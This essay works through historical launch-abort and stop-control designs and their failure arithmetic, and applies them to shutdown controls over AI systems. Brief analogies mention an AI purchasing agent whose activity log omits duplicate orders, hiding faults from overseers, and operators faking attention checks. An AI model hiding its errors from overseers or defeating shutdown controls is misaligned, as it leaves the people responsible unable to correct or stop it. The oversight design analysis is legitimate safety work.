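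The two-person rule delayed the abort by about four seconds, the time between Shevchenko's button press and Mochalov's. If either lieutenant had been able to transmit the command alone, the crew's margin would have been seven or eight seconds instead of three or four.

A worse danger was that the second press would come too late to count. Mochalov pressed with one second left. If he had missed the five-second limit, both men would presumably have had to press again, with only four or five seconds before the rocket fell. Because they sat in separate rooms, Shevchenko might not have known that his first press hadn't counted. The time limit makes sense as protection against two unrelated mistakes causing an abort, but it could also block an abort that both men intended if one of them pressed too slowly.

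### Whether a handle in the cabin would have helped

Titov and Strekalov had no window through which to see the fire. According to The Space Review, they felt a wave of vibration about a minute before launch, a pause, and then a second wave so strong that Strekalov thought the rocket would blow up. Titov at first blamed the wind, which was gusting to 43 kilometres an hour, but within seconds he realised that it was something much more serious. The escape rocket fired at the peak of the second wave, surprising both men.

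In Evans's account, the crew heard urgent talk among the controllers and tightened their harnesses. Drew Ex Machina also reports that they tightened their harnesses, expecting an abort. Evans places the two waves of vibration at the moment the escape rocket fired, with only a swaying of the rocket before that. The Space Review's account of the vibration deserves more weight because it relies on published interviews with Titov. If the harness story is right, the crew realized at least a few seconds before the escape rocket fired that they needed to escape.

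If the crew had had an abort handle, they could have gained as much as ten seconds by pulling it at the first vibration, but Titov thought then that he was feeling the wind. A commander who aborted on that evidence would eventually abort on a gusty night when nothing was wrong, subjecting his crew to at least 10 g and firing a rocket motor just above a fully fuelled launch vehicle. The 1966 accident showed what such a firing could do to a pad, although nobody should be standing beside the rocket a minute before launch.

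Pulling the handle during the second wave would have been more defensible. That wave began perhaps four or five seconds before the actual escape. Allowing for reaction time, the crew might have gained two or three seconds, or none.

The handle would have been more useful if someone in the bunker had told the crew to pull it. Shumilin saw the fire first and knew what it was. If he had shouted to the crew instead of to Shevchenko, and Titov had responded within two seconds, they would have left about four seconds earlier than they did. The cosmonauts would then have been carrying out a decision made on the ground, much as Apollo crews could with a red lamp in the cabin and the commander's hand controller. But the Soviet designers could have saved about the same four seconds without giving the crew any control, by letting one lieutenant fire the escape rocket.

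So a handle would probably not have changed the result in 1983, and it would have saved little time. The argument for having one is that the radio could have failed too. Titov later said that the wind helped to save them by bending the flames away from the top of the rocket. He thought that in still air the fire would have surrounded the spacecraft with electrically charged gas and blocked the radio command. The fire had probably already cut the cables, so a wire from the cabin to the escape rocket might then have been the only way left to trigger it. The crew might also have lost voice contact with the controllers, and would then have had only vibration to go on and a few seconds to act.

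They might have managed it, since by then Strekalov believed that the rocket was about to explode. That slim chance has to be weighed against the risk, on every launch, that a crew with a handle would pull it by mistake. The 1983 fire doesn't show how large that risk is. The best evidence comes from spacecraft whose crews did have a trigger.

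## Crew-held triggers in Vostok, Mercury and later American spacecraft

Between 1961 and 1975, American astronauts lifted off 31 times in Mercury, Gemini and Apollo capsules with an abort trigger within reach, and they never used it. This is some evidence that crews with an abort trigger won't pull it by mistake, but the sample is small. If crews aborted by mistake on one launch in eleven, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no mistaken aborts in 31 launches. How crews responded when something went wrong is better evidence than the number of launches without an abort.

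In each of these capsules, the ground could also start an abort or at least ask for one. Vostok, the Soviet capsule that carried Yuri Gagarin into orbit on 12 April 1961, may not belong among the capsules with crew-held triggers, because its pilot probably could not fire his own escape system during launch.

### Who could fire the Vostok ejection seat

Vostok had no escape rocket. Its single cosmonaut sat in an ejection seat, which was used both for emergency escape and for leaving the capsule before a normal landing. Fighter pilots fire their own ejection seats, so one might assume that a cosmonaut could too.

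For the first 40 seconds of the launch, though, ejecting Gagarin required someone to give a password over a red telephone in the bunker. Korolev sat at a small table with the telephone and a two-way radio. Only three people knew the password: Korolev, his deputy Leonid Voskresensky, and Anatoly Kirillov, who would later be in charge of the fatal Soyuz launch attempt of 1966. This resembles the code word of 1983, except that no second person seems to have had to agree.

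Later in the ascent, automatic equipment could separate the spacecraft from a failing rocket. It did so on 22 December 1960, when the third stage of a rocket carrying two dogs shut down early, 425 seconds into the flight. The capsule came down in a remote part of Siberia, about 3,500 kilometres from the launch site. The hatch should have blown off two and a half seconds before the ejection seat fired, but both fired at once. The seat struck the side of the opening and stayed inside. The dogs were cold but unhurt.

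The best evidence that the cosmonaut had no trigger of his own is in Gerovitch's *Human-Machine Issues in the Soviet Space Program*. He lists only two things a Vostok pilot could do by hand in an emergency: turn the spacecraft to the correct angle for its return and fire the braking engine. He also writes that American astronauts could activate the escape system and cosmonauts could not.

Accounts of Gagarin's descent complicate this slightly. At seven kilometres, the hatch above his head blew away and the seat carried him out. According to Gizmodo's *Mr Gagarin's Wild Ride*, in his published account he wondered for a moment whether he had ejected himself. Vladimir Yazdovsky, who directed the medical preparations and was with the ground controllers, remembered that Gagarin had triggered the ejection, although it was supposed to be automatic. Gagarin's version deserves more weight, since he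 was in the seat. If Yazdovsky was right, the seat had a manual control, which might have worked during launch too. But Gerovitch's list and the story of the red telephone both make one unlikely.

The ejection seat offered limited protection, whoever held the trigger. Ryan (2023), in *The Difficulties with Replacing Crew Launch Abort Systems with Designed Reliability*, explains that an ejection seat works only within a narrow range of altitudes and speeds. The parachute has no time to open if the person ejects too low, and the force of the air can kill them if they eject too fast.

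Vostok's engineers had little hope of saving a crew early in a launch, but they still took the ejection seat seriously. On the morning of Gagarin's flight, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Vostok lifts off!*, a light in the bunker failed to confirm that the hatch was armed for ejection. With Gagarin inside, three technicians at the top of the rocket spent almost an hour removing all thirty of the hatch's screws, closing it again and waiting for the right signal.

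### The code lock on Gagarin's controls

To return to Earth, a Vostok had to point its engine in the right direction and fire it to slow down. If the automatic equipment failed, the cosmonaut could do both by hand, which in effect gave him the power to end the flight. On Gagarin's flight, the designers put a numeric lock on these controls.

Nobody knew how weightlessness would affect a person's mind. The Vostok designer Oleg Ivanovsky told Isachenkov (2011), in *First Man in Space*, that there were "wild fears" that a man could go mad. According to AmericaSpace's *'Poyekhali!' Remembering Our First Space Voyager (Part 1)* (2014), the original plan was to fit a keypad and keep its three-digit combination on the ground. If Gagarin needed to take over, the controllers would radio him the combination once they were satisfied that he was sane.

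Under this plan, a sane cosmonaut would have no way to unlock his controls if the radio failed. The designers therefore put the combination in a sealed envelope in the cabin. If the spacecraft lost its command link with the ground, authority would pass to Gagarin, who could open the envelope and unlock the controls.

Accounts differ about who wanted the lock. James Oberg's *Red Star in Orbit* (1981) blames the doctors and says Korolev objected that the radio was more likely to fail than the autopilot. In Gerovitch's account, the leading physician, Yazdovsky, wanted to give Gagarin more to do, and Korolev insisted that Gagarin touch nothing. Korolev may have distrusted both the pilot and the radio. He may also have been under pressure. Nine days before the flight, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev asked about the cosmonaut's working capacity and psychological stability, and Korolev had to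 give his personal assurance. Gerovitch's account is probably better because he could draw on diaries and memoirs that Russians published after the Soviet Union collapsed. Oberg also gave the code as 1-4-5, while later histories give it as 1-2-5.

The worry about the radio was justified. In The Space Review's *Declassified documents offer a new perspective on Yuri Gagarin's flight*, the historian Asif Siddiqi described a secret report on the flight that he had found in a Moscow archive. The voice radio worked well for about 23 minutes after launch. Gagarin then switched to short wave, and two of the ground stations heard nothing from him. A third had two-way contact for four minutes, and Moscow had it for about one. So for most of the hour before the braking engine fired, nobody on the ground could have read him a code.

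Gagarin might have survived a lockout. He had supplies for about ten days, and the controllers would probably have got the code to him on a later orbit. But his rocket had put him higher than planned, into an orbit that would have taken about 30 days to decay. He could not have waited to fall back to Earth, so he would have needed the automatic equipment or the code. In the end, the automatic equipment pointed the spacecraft correctly and fired the engine, and he never needed the envelope.

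The envelope still worked as a crude test of competence, since a panicking man might fail to open it, read three digits and key them in. But Gagarin would have given himself the test, and he could have passed it without opening the envelope, because people who trusted him had quietly told him the code. Ivanovsky, who helped him into the capsule, later said that he had told Gagarin the numbers before launch and found that he already knew them.

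The designers had good reason to lock the control, because its holder might lose his mind. But their first remedy introduced a more likely failure, in which the holder was sane but the person with the key could not reach him. An AI developer that locks a customer out of a control for fear of misuse runs the same risk.

### Several ways to abort a Mercury launch

Mercury, the first American crewed spacecraft, gave its pilot far more to do than Vostok did. Gerovitch compares their instrument panels. Vostok's had 4 switches and 35 indicators, and Mercury's had 56 switches and 76 indicators. Soviet designers liked to explain the difference by weight. Their rocket could lift about 4.5 tonnes and the American one less than 2, so their spacecraft could carry duplicate sets of automatic equipment, while the Americans had to rely on the pilot. Gerovitch isn't persuaded, because the designers could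 have used the spare weight for better manual controls, so the argument makes sense only to someone who already prefers machines to pilots.

Mercury's escape system was a rocket on a tower above the capsule, much like Apollo's. The astronaut had an abort handle by his left hand. An automatic system monitored the launch vehicle and could trigger an abort too. On the Redstone, the small rocket NASA used for the first short flights, it checked for loss of engine pressure, loss of electrical power, and turning too far or too fast. Controllers could also start an abort, by cable from the blockhouse before lift-off and by radio afterwards.

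Under this any-one rule, each holder could stop the launch alone. The rule protects well against an incapacitated holder. If the astronaut had fainted, the sensors or the controllers could still have saved him, and if the radio had failed, he still had his handle. But any of the three could also have caused a false abort.

The most famous failure of the Mercury escape system, which was neither a missed abort nor a false one, happened on 21 November 1960, when NASA tried to launch the uncrewed Mercury-Redstone 1. The rocket rose about ten centimetres, its engine shut down, and it settled back on the pad. The escape rocket then fired and flew away, leaving the capsule on top of the launch vehicle. A few seconds later, the capsule's parachutes came out and hung down the side.

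The cause was a pair of electrical connectors at the rocket's base. They separated in the wrong order as the rocket rose, and a stray current shut down the engine. The capsule's equipment treated the shutdown as the normal end of powered flight and discarded the escape tower, which is no longer needed at that point in a successful launch. On this flight the automatic abort system could report a problem but could not trigger an abort, and nobody had ordered one.

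The controllers now had a fully fuelled rocket with live explosive charges and no connection they could use to make it safe. A gust might have filled the parachute and pulled the stack over. Someone suggested shooting holes in the propellant tanks with a rifle. The controllers instead left the rocket alone until the next morning, when its batteries had run down and its liquid oxygen had boiled off, and nobody was hurt. Six years later, at Baikonur, people went out to a failed Soyuz within half an hour. If they had stayed in the bunker as long as the Americans did, the escape rocket would have fired with nobody near it.

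Mercury had three independent ways to trigger an escape, but all of them depended on a single escape rocket. Once that rocket was gone on Mercury-Redstone 1, neither the controllers' abort command nor the abort handle would have saved an astronaut aboard. An AI system can have the same weakness if several people hold stop buttons that all send their signals through one server.

### Schirra's decision on Gemini 6

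Gemini, the two-man capsule that followed Mercury, relied on its crew to start an abort more than any other American design. It had ejection seats instead of an escape tower. Sensors in its Titan II rocket could alert the crew to faults but could not start an escape, and ground controllers could only light an abort lamp. Each astronaut had a ring between his knees, and pulling either ring fired both seats.

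On 12 December 1965, Walter Schirra and Thomas Stafford were about to take off in Gemini 6 to meet another Gemini already in orbit. The engines lit, then shut down just over a second later. A plug at the base of the rocket had dropped out too soon, which started the mission clock in the cabin as if the rocket had lifted off. Under the mission rules, a running clock with the engines off meant that the rocket had left the pad and was about to fall back and explode, so the crew were supposed to eject.

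Schirra did not pull the ring. He had felt no movement and correctly concluded that the rocket was still on the pad. Technicians got both men out safely, and engineers found a second fault, a dust cover left inside an engine. The crew flew the same rocket three days later.

Schirra's sense of motion was better evidence than his instruments. The clock was only an indirect sign of lift-off, just as the tilt of a gyroscope was an indirect sign of a falling rocket in 1966, and both were misleading. An automatic trigger that followed the Gemini mission rules would have ejected the crew unnecessarily. But a crew's sense of motion is not always a good guide. In 1983, Titov and Strekalov felt their burning rocket shake and at first blamed the wind.

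Any judgment of Schirra's decision should also consider the risks of ejecting. Ryan's view that ejection seats are ineffective on the pad is too strong for Gemini, whose designers meant the seats to throw the crew clear of an explosion there, but the astronauts had little faith in them. The cabin had also been full of pure oxygen, and Stafford later said the seat rockets might have set the crew's suits on fire.

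So Schirra had a strong personal reason not to abort, and good evidence that he didn't need to. This probably helps explain why no American crew ever made a false abort. People who will suffer from a halt are slow to order one, and that reluctance could also keep them from ordering one when the danger is real. Gemini 6 doesn't show how serious that risk is, because the rocket never left the pad.

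### Apollo's automatic trigger and the commander's veto

On Apollo, NASA again combined an automatic trigger with a manual one, but it also let the crew switch the automatic one off. NASA describes three switches on the main display console. One disabled all automatic aborts, another disabled only the response to failed engines, and the third disabled only the response to turning too fast. The crew set all three to automatic before lift-off and turned them off before the first stage separated. If they forgot, equipment in the rocket did it for them.

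The commander could therefore both start an abort and prevent the equipment from starting one. He could base either decision on the display. One light came on if the rocket was turning too fast, another if its guidance unit could no longer determine which way the rocket was pointing, and a set of yellow lights showed which engines were below full thrust.

A lockout also prevented the automatic trigger from working before lift-off. Soviet engineers adopted the same precaution only after their false abort killed three people. On the pad, only the Apollo commander could fire the escape rocket, and on Soyuz only the Launch Director can, so each design depends on one party during the countdown. If smoke had overcome an Apollo commander, controllers could have lit his abort lamp but could not have fired the rocket themselves.

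The commander's judgement was severely tested on 14 November 1969, when lightning struck Apollo 12 twice in the first minute of its ascent. Warning lights came on across the panel, the capsule's main power supplies went offline, and its guidance platform lost alignment. Pete Conrad, the commander, had the abort control at hand and many warnings that gave him reason to use it. But the rocket's separate guidance unit was still steering correctly, and he waited. John Aaron, a flight controller, recognised the pattern of garbled data and told the crew which switch to move. Once the data was restored, the crew and ground controllers brought the power supplies back, and the mission landed on the Moon five days after launch.

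Apollo 12 is stronger evidence than Gemini 6 against the fear that crews would abort too readily, because Apollo's escape tower was much less frightening than Gemini's ejection seats and Conrad's instruments were far more alarming than Schirra's. The ground also knew more than the crew. The controllers could not fire the escape rocket, but they helped by explaining what was wrong.

The Space Shuttle shows that a crew-held abort trigger helps only if the vehicle has a way to save the crew. Ryan describes how its planners expected to bring the whole vehicle home after an engine failure, either by turning back to the launch site, landing across the Atlantic, circling the Earth once or continuing to a lower orbit. During parts of the ascent, the crew had no way to survive the loss of two or three engines. They also had no way to survive a major failure of the solid rocket boosters. The two pilots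 had ejection seats on the first test flights, but NASA removed the seats once the Shuttle began carrying larger crews, because it could not fit one for everyone. When a booster failed on Challenger in 1986, all seven people aboard died, and neither the crew nor ground controllers had an abort option that could have saved them.

### What NASA requires today

NASA has since gone back to giving the abort several triggers. Its standard for crewed spacecraft, approved in December 2023 (NASA, 2023), requires the spacecraft to be able to abort at any point from the launch pad to orbit, after a complete loss of thrust or a loss of control over its direction. Automatic equipment must start the abort when it detects an impending catastrophe, and the crew and ground control must each be able to start one too.

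The ground's power to fire the escape system is the main change from Apollo. NASA's *HR-7142*, the software handbook page explaining this requirement, describes how loss of cabin pressure, violent shaking or a crew member's medical emergency could leave a crew unable to trigger an abort during ascent. The handbook recommends two separate command paths with independent processors, so that one fault cannot block the ground's abort command. It also recommends checking each command to guard against accidental or malicious use.

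In the table, "ground" means launch or mission control, not the range safety officer.

| Spacecraft | Automatic trigger during launch | Crew | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vostok | Yes, at least later in the ascent | Probably not | Yes, in the first 40 seconds |
| Mercury | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini | No | Yes, either astronaut | Abort lamp only |
| Apollo | First 100 seconds after lift-off | Yes, the commander | Abort lamp only |
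| Soyuz | Yes, after lift-off | No | Yes |
| NASA's current standard | Required | Required | Required |

NASA has also kept a version of the Apollo crew's veto. The crew must be able to override high-level automation, including an automatic abort, unless taking over would cause a catastrophe. During the first minute of a launch there will often be no safe way to take over, so the veto will be most useful when events are slow enough for someone to check whether the sensors are wrong.

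The standard also requires the spacecraft to be able to perform the functions that keep the crew alive without any communication with Earth. Once in orbit, or on the way to the Moon, it must be able to end the mission and return without help. NASA wants the ground to be able to save a crew who cannot act, but it does not want the crew's survival to depend on contact with the ground. Under the same rule, Vostok could not have used a code that existed only on the ground.

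The Soyuz would not meet this standard, because its crew cannot start an abort during launch, but this does not prove that it is less safe. According to Ryan, it had made 147 crewed launches by early 2023, and the crew did not clearly need their own trigger in any of its three aborts. NASA's case for a third holder rests on foreseeable failures rather than on an accident in which a crew died because they had no trigger. The case is still reasonable, because the radio and the sensors could fail together.

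### The range safety officer

All the triggers in the table protect the crew, whereas the range safety officer's switch protects the public. The officer works for the launch range and is not responsible for the mission's success. Before a launch, range staff draw limits on a map, and if the rocket heads past them towards populated land, the officer can destroy it without the agreement of the crew or the flight director. On some newer rockets, including the Falcon 9 that carries astronauts to the International Space Station, an onboard computer applies the limits instead.

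The officer's independence matters because the others who might hold the trigger have reasons to hesitate. The crew hopes to reach orbit, and the mission team has spent years working on the rocket. Either might give an erratic rocket a few more seconds to recover while it moves closer to a town. An officer whose only task is to compare the rocket's track with a line on a map is less likely to wait.

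The range safety officer's destruct switch could also kill the crew, so engineers have to make sure the capsule escapes before the rocket explodes. This worked in an uncrewed Mercury test in April 1961, when an Atlas rocket climbed straight up instead of turning out over the Atlantic. The escape rocket pulled the capsule away, and the range safety officer destroyed the Atlas about 40 seconds after lift-off. The capsule landed by parachute in good enough condition for NASA to fly it again.

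NASA now requires that, on a rocket with a destruct system, a destruct command automatically starts an abort and the explosion is delayed long enough for the crew to get clear. Each programme may choose whether the abort begins with the range safety officer's first command, which arms the charges, or the second, which fires them. NASA records that on Apollo the officer could light the red abort lamp in the cabin after lift-off, but the commander still had to act on it.

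The delay puts the public at more risk, since an errant rocket keeps flying for those seconds. The range accepts this because destroying the rocket immediately would kill the crew. The delay is a useful precedent for an AI overseer with the power to shut down a company's system. The overseer's order could start the operator's own procedure for reaching a safe state, and the shutdown would happen after a fixed time limit regardless. The operator would have time to protect the people who depend on the system but could not refuse the shutdown.

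The early uncrewed Vostoks carried explosives to keep the capsule out of foreign hands, rather than to protect the public. On the flight of 1 December 1960, the braking engine cut out early, and the capsule, with two dogs aboard, was going to land outside the Soviet Union. When a sensor failed to detect re-entry at the expected time, the charge destroyed the capsule and killed the dogs. Three weeks later, the capsule with the stuck seat came down in Siberia with a charge set to go off 60 hours after landing. Rescuers arrived after the deadline and disarmed it, not knowing that its cables had burnt through.

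In March 1961, when the State Commission met to approve Gagarin's flight, the KGB's representative, Pyotr Ivashutin, wanted to put the same device on the crewed Vostok. Like a range safety officer, he was independent of the crew and the engineers, but his purpose was to protect state secrets. Everyone else at the meeting opposed him, and he backed down.

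## Missed halts, false halts and holders who cannot act

If each holder of an abort switch can act alone, adding another holder makes missed halts rarer and false halts more common. Whether to add one depends on how often each holder fails and how much harm each kind of failure does. Reliable figures for crews and launch controllers do not exist, so the launch figures below are invented. They help identify which facts matter most.

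### The arithmetic of adding a holder

Suppose the ground fails to abort in 5 emergencies out of 100, a probability of 0.05. The crew cannot act in 20, perhaps because they are unconscious or violent shaking keeps their hands from the controls. They miss one in ten of the other 80, which adds 8, so they fail to abort in 28 emergencies out of 100, a probability of 0.28. Suppose also that on a normal launch the ground aborts by mistake with a probability of 0.001 and the crew with a probability of 0.004.

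This calculation assumes for now that these failures are independent, so a miss by the ground does not make a miss by the crew more likely. Under an any-one rule, an emergency goes unanswered only if both miss it, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.28 = 0.014. A normal launch goes ahead only if neither halts it by mistake, which has a probability of 0.999 × 0.996 = 0.995, so the probability of a false halt is about 0.005.

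Under an all-must-agree rule, the ground and the crew must both act in an emergency. The probability that they do is 0.95 × 0.72 = 0.684, so the probability of a missed halt is 0.316. That is worse than the crew would do alone, because an unconscious crew also prevents the ground from halting the launch. In return, a false halt requires two mistakes on the same launch, which has a probability of 0.001 × 0.004 = 0.000004, or four in a million.

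Economists have studied the same trade-off in firms. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) examined how an organisation's structure affects the way its members' errors in rejecting good projects and accepting bad ones add up. Engineers who design automatic shutdown systems for industrial plants call the any-one rule "one-out-of-two voting". In an example in Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018), adding a second device cuts the probability of a missed shutdown from 0.033 to 0.0014 and doubles the rate of false shutdowns. According to GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, designers accept the extra false shutdowns in return for a more reliable system.

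Suppose that 100 of 10,000 launches have an emergency. The ground alone would miss 5 of them. With the crew's trigger added under an any-one rule, the ground and crew together would miss 1.4, so adding the crew prevents 3.6 missed halts. It also raises false halts in the 9,900 normal launches from about 10 to about 49.5, an increase of 39.6, or 11 for each missed halt prevented. Adding the crew is therefore worthwhile if a missed halt is more than about 11 times as bad as a false one.

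If a missed halt kills the crew and a false one destroys a rocket and leaves them bruised, most people would judge the missed halt more than 11 times as bad. They might not if technicians were around the rocket on the pad, as in 1966. This threshold rises as emergencies become rarer, reaching 111 at one emergency in 1,000 launches. It is around 16 if a person has to trigger the escape about once in 147 launches, as the Soyuz record suggests.

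Adding a ground trigger to a crew-only system is a much easier decision. Missed halts fall from 28 to 1.4 per 10,000 launches, while false halts rise by only about 10, so the change is worthwhile even if a missed halt does less than half as much harm as a false one. This supports NASA's decision to give the ground a trigger it lacked on Apollo.

Replacing ground-only control with a rule that all holders must agree to a halt would prevent about 10 false halts and cause 26.6 missed ones. The change is worthwhile only if a false halt does at least 2.7 times as much harm as a missed one. That weighting would be perverse for a crewed rocket, but it could be right for an AI model with thousands of customers if only one of them is at risk.

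### Failures with a common cause

Assuming that the holders fail independently makes the any-one rule look better than it is. Suppose the ground misses only emergencies that the crew also miss, such as a fault that no instrument shows. Adding the crew as a second holder then leaves missed halts at 0.05 but still raises false halts to 0.005.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of teaching slides, distinguish the root cause from the "coupling factor", a shared feature that exposes several components to it. Their examples of coupling factors include the same software, staff, procedures and location. They give a formula for two identical devices, either of which can shut down a plant:

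P ≈ [(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

P is the average probability that both devices have failed when the plant needs them. Each device develops hidden faults at a rate λ, engineers test it at intervals of τ, and β is the share of its faults that have a common cause. The first term, for two separate faults, is small because it is the square of a small number. The second term, for a single cause that disables both devices, can be larger even when β is modest, because it is not squared.

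In Kenexis's example, a single device fails with a probability of 0.033. This probability equals λτ / 2, so λτ is 0.066. With β at zero, the formula gives about 0.0014 for two devices, the figure Kenexis published. With β at 15 percent, it gives 0.006, so the second device makes a missed shutdown about 5 times less likely instead of 24 times.

A value of 15 percent is realistic for industrial equipment. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and suggested values from 11 percent for pressure safety valves to 20 percent for fire dampers, up from 5 to 7 percent in an earlier handbook. The share varied widely between installations, so these averages are rough. Two people who trained together and watch the same screen may well share more of their failures than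 two valves do.

A second holder keeps most of its value unless many failures are shared. If 15 percent of the ground's misses had a cause that also stopped the crew, both would miss 0.0075 of emergencies for that reason and about 0.0117 through separate failures. With this total of about 0.019, the threshold for adding the crew would rise from 11 to 13. If half of the ground's misses had a shared cause, the threshold would be about 21.

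The safety engineering firm exida explains that common causes have the opposite effects under an all-must-agree rule. Missed halts become slightly rarer, because two failures in the same emergency block one halt instead of two, but the protection against false halts can disappear. If the crew made a mistake every time the ground did, for example because both relied on the same faulty gauge, false halts would rise from four in a million to 1,000 in a million.

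A furniture manufacturer and the developer of its purchasing agent might both judge the agent by its own activity log. If the log left out duplicate orders, neither would see a reason to stop the agent.

### The cost of delay

A halt can also fail because it comes too late. Suppose a burning rocket explodes after 20 seconds on average, and the risk of explosion in each second is the same however long the fire has burned. The time to explosion then follows an exponential distribution, and the probability that the rocket explodes within t seconds is 1 − e^(−t/20). If the abort comes after 10 seconds, the rocket explodes first in 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 percent, of cases. If it comes after 3 seconds, the rocket explodes first in 1 − e^(−0.15), or 14 percent.

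Suppose the ground needs 10 seconds to act and the crew need 3. Ten seconds is close to the ground's delay in 1983. Three seconds is generous to the crew, given how little Titov and Strekalov could tell from inside the capsule. The ground acts in 95 percent of emergencies and is in time for 61 percent of those, so it saves the crew in 58 percent of all emergencies. The crew act in 72 percent and are in time for 86 percent of those, so they save themselves in 62 percent.

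| Arrangement | Missed halts, ignoring delay | Missed halts, including delay | False halts per normal launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground only | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.001 |
| Crew only | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.004 |
| Any-one rule | 0.014 | 0.22 | 0.005 |
| All-must-agree rule | 0.316 | 0.59 | 0.000004 |

The crew previously looked more than five times worse than the ground, but are now slightly better. Adding them to a ground-only system is now worthwhile if a missed halt is about twice as bad as a false one, whereas before it had to be 11 times as bad. Requiring all holders to agree works badly because the halt never happens until the slower holder agrees.

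The exponential distribution probably overstates the risk from the first few seconds of delay, because a fire needs time to reach the propellant tanks. If no rocket exploded within 12 seconds, a 10-second delay would add no risk, but a 13-second delay could be fatal.

A delay matters more when the harm happens faster. If the purchasing agent's mistaken orders become impossible to cancel after two days on average, then by the same formula an hour's delay would make the halt too late in 2 percent of cases. The manufacturer would have time to consult the developer before stopping the agent, but not if the agent were emptying a bank account in seconds.

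### The unilateralist's curse

Under an any-one rule, false halts become more common as the number of holders grows. Ten holders who each made as many mistakes as the crew in the example would together stop about 4 percent of normal launches. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a general form of this problem. When several people can each take an action alone, somebody will take it too often, even if they all want only the common good.

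In their model, each person estimates the value of an action with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then wrongly acts 16 percent of the time. The chance that four people all hold back is 0.84⁴, or about 0.50, so somebody goes ahead about half the time. None of them is biased, but the person with the most favourable estimate decides for everyone. Many landowners could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, and one of them, Thomas Austin, did so, thinking that a few could do little harm.

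Stopping a system is also an action, so the unilateralist's curse applies when any one holder can halt the system, and the most alarmed holder decides. Requiring all holders to agree doesn't remove the curse, because a single refusal then blocks the halt and the least alarmed holder decides. Bostrom and colleagues call this "spoiling" and treat it as the same curse in reverse. Their examples include the veto in the United Nations Security Council.

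The unilateralist's curse is probably a smaller danger for halts than for most actions. Bostrom and colleagues accept that it is milder when people can undo the action, although undoing it takes resources and the parties may keep reversing each other's decisions. This applies to a purchasing agent, which a manufacturer can restart after an hour's pause, but not to a capsule that has separated from its rocket.

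The model also assumes that nobody has a private reason to hold back, but people with a stop button often do, as Schirra did on Gemini 6. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues more broadly that conformity, loyalty and fear of punishment already keep people from acting alone, and that many who did so anyway have benefited the world. Bostrom and colleagues concede that this may be true of history, but reply that the curse still matters where these inhibitions are weak.

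People seem strongly inhibited about pressing stop buttons, judging by the escalator death near Boston and the record of American crews. Excessive halts are therefore more likely to come from automatic triggers and from holders who lose nothing by halting.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks institutions often limit the curse, because negotiation makes the parties share what they know. He expects it to cause the most trouble with rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups. An AI system's overseer, operator and developer, each with a separate stop button, could not yet rely on established habits of consulting one another.

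One remedy is for each holder to demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, a person who decides alone should act on any positive estimate, but each of two people should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54, and each of four for at least 1. Armstrong gives equivalent advice to people who can each block a project: assume the project is more beneficial than it looks to them. Both adjustments treat the other holders' inaction as evidence that no halt is needed.

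Treating silence as evidence against an emergency is risky when the silent holder may be unconscious. In the launch example, a crew who are certainly able to act stay silent in 10 percent of emergencies and 99.6 percent of normal launches. If they are silent, the ground should cut its estimate of the odds of an emergency to a tenth of its previous value. But if the crew may be incapacitated, they stay silent in 28 percent of emergencies, and the ground should cut its estimate only to a little over a quarter.

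Alternatively, the group can name one person to decide. Bostrom and colleagues show that even an arbitrary choice, such as the tallest member, removes the group's bias towards acting. The Soyuz Launch Director has this role on the pad, but the abort then depends entirely on one person.

A majority vote avoids this weakness and does well in the model. If three independent holders were each as reliable as the ground in the launch example, and any two could order a halt, they would miss 0.7% of emergencies and make three false halts in a million normal launches. Both rates are lower than those for the ground alone, provided the second vote arrives in time.

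### The dead man's pedal at Waterfall

Designers can also decide in advance what a system does when its holder stops responding. The classic loss-of-signal default is the railway dead man's control, a handle or pedal that the driver must hold in position to keep the train moving. If the driver collapses and lets go, the equipment cuts the power and applies the emergency brakes.

The same default would cause many false halts on a rocket. Suppose that losing the crew's signal started an abort. The crew's missed-halt rate would fall from 0.28 to 0.08, and the combined rate under an any-one rule would fall from 0.014 to 0.004. But if the signal also dropped out on one normal launch in 200, the false-halt rate would double to about 0.010. Over 10,000 launches, the default would prevent one missed halt and cause about 49 false ones. Railways can accept many more false halts for each missed halt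 prevented, because a false halt usually only delays a train.

A dead man's control works only if incapacity interrupts the signal. On 31 January 2003 a passenger train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, and accelerated at full power into a curve. It overturned at about 117 kilometres an hour, killing the driver and six of the 47 passengers. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* found it highly probable that a medical condition had incapacitated the driver, and concluded that the weight of his legs had probably held the dead man's pedal in position.

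The pedal applied the brakes if the driver pressed too lightly or too hard, so a dead weight was supposed to trigger it. But in 1988, the year these trains entered service, an instructor reported that the weight of his legs alone could hold the pedal in the position that kept the brakes off. The manufacturer at first could not reproduce the problem, then wrote in 1991 that it was theoretically possible for a driver heavier than 115 kilograms. The driver at Waterfall weighed about 118 kilograms. After the accident, investigators put police volunteers of his build in a simulator, and the volunteers held the pedal there without trying.

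Some drivers had also defeated the pedal on purpose, by wedging a flagstick between it and the desk. Investigators found wear marks consistent with this in all 29 cars they sampled. People get tired of constantly proving that they are paying attention, and they look for ways to fake it. An AI operator who had to click "continue" every few minutes might well write a script to do it.

The train had a second holder, a guard with a working emergency brake and the authority to use it, and the railway counted on him as a defence against an incapacitated driver. He never used the brake. Fifteen minutes of fast running had probably dulled his sense of speed, and he realised that the train was out of control only when it failed to slow at the usual place, which was too late. His employer had not trained him to recognise a runaway train, and junior guards were often reluctant to challenge drivers.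 He was also probably very tired, as the driver may have been.

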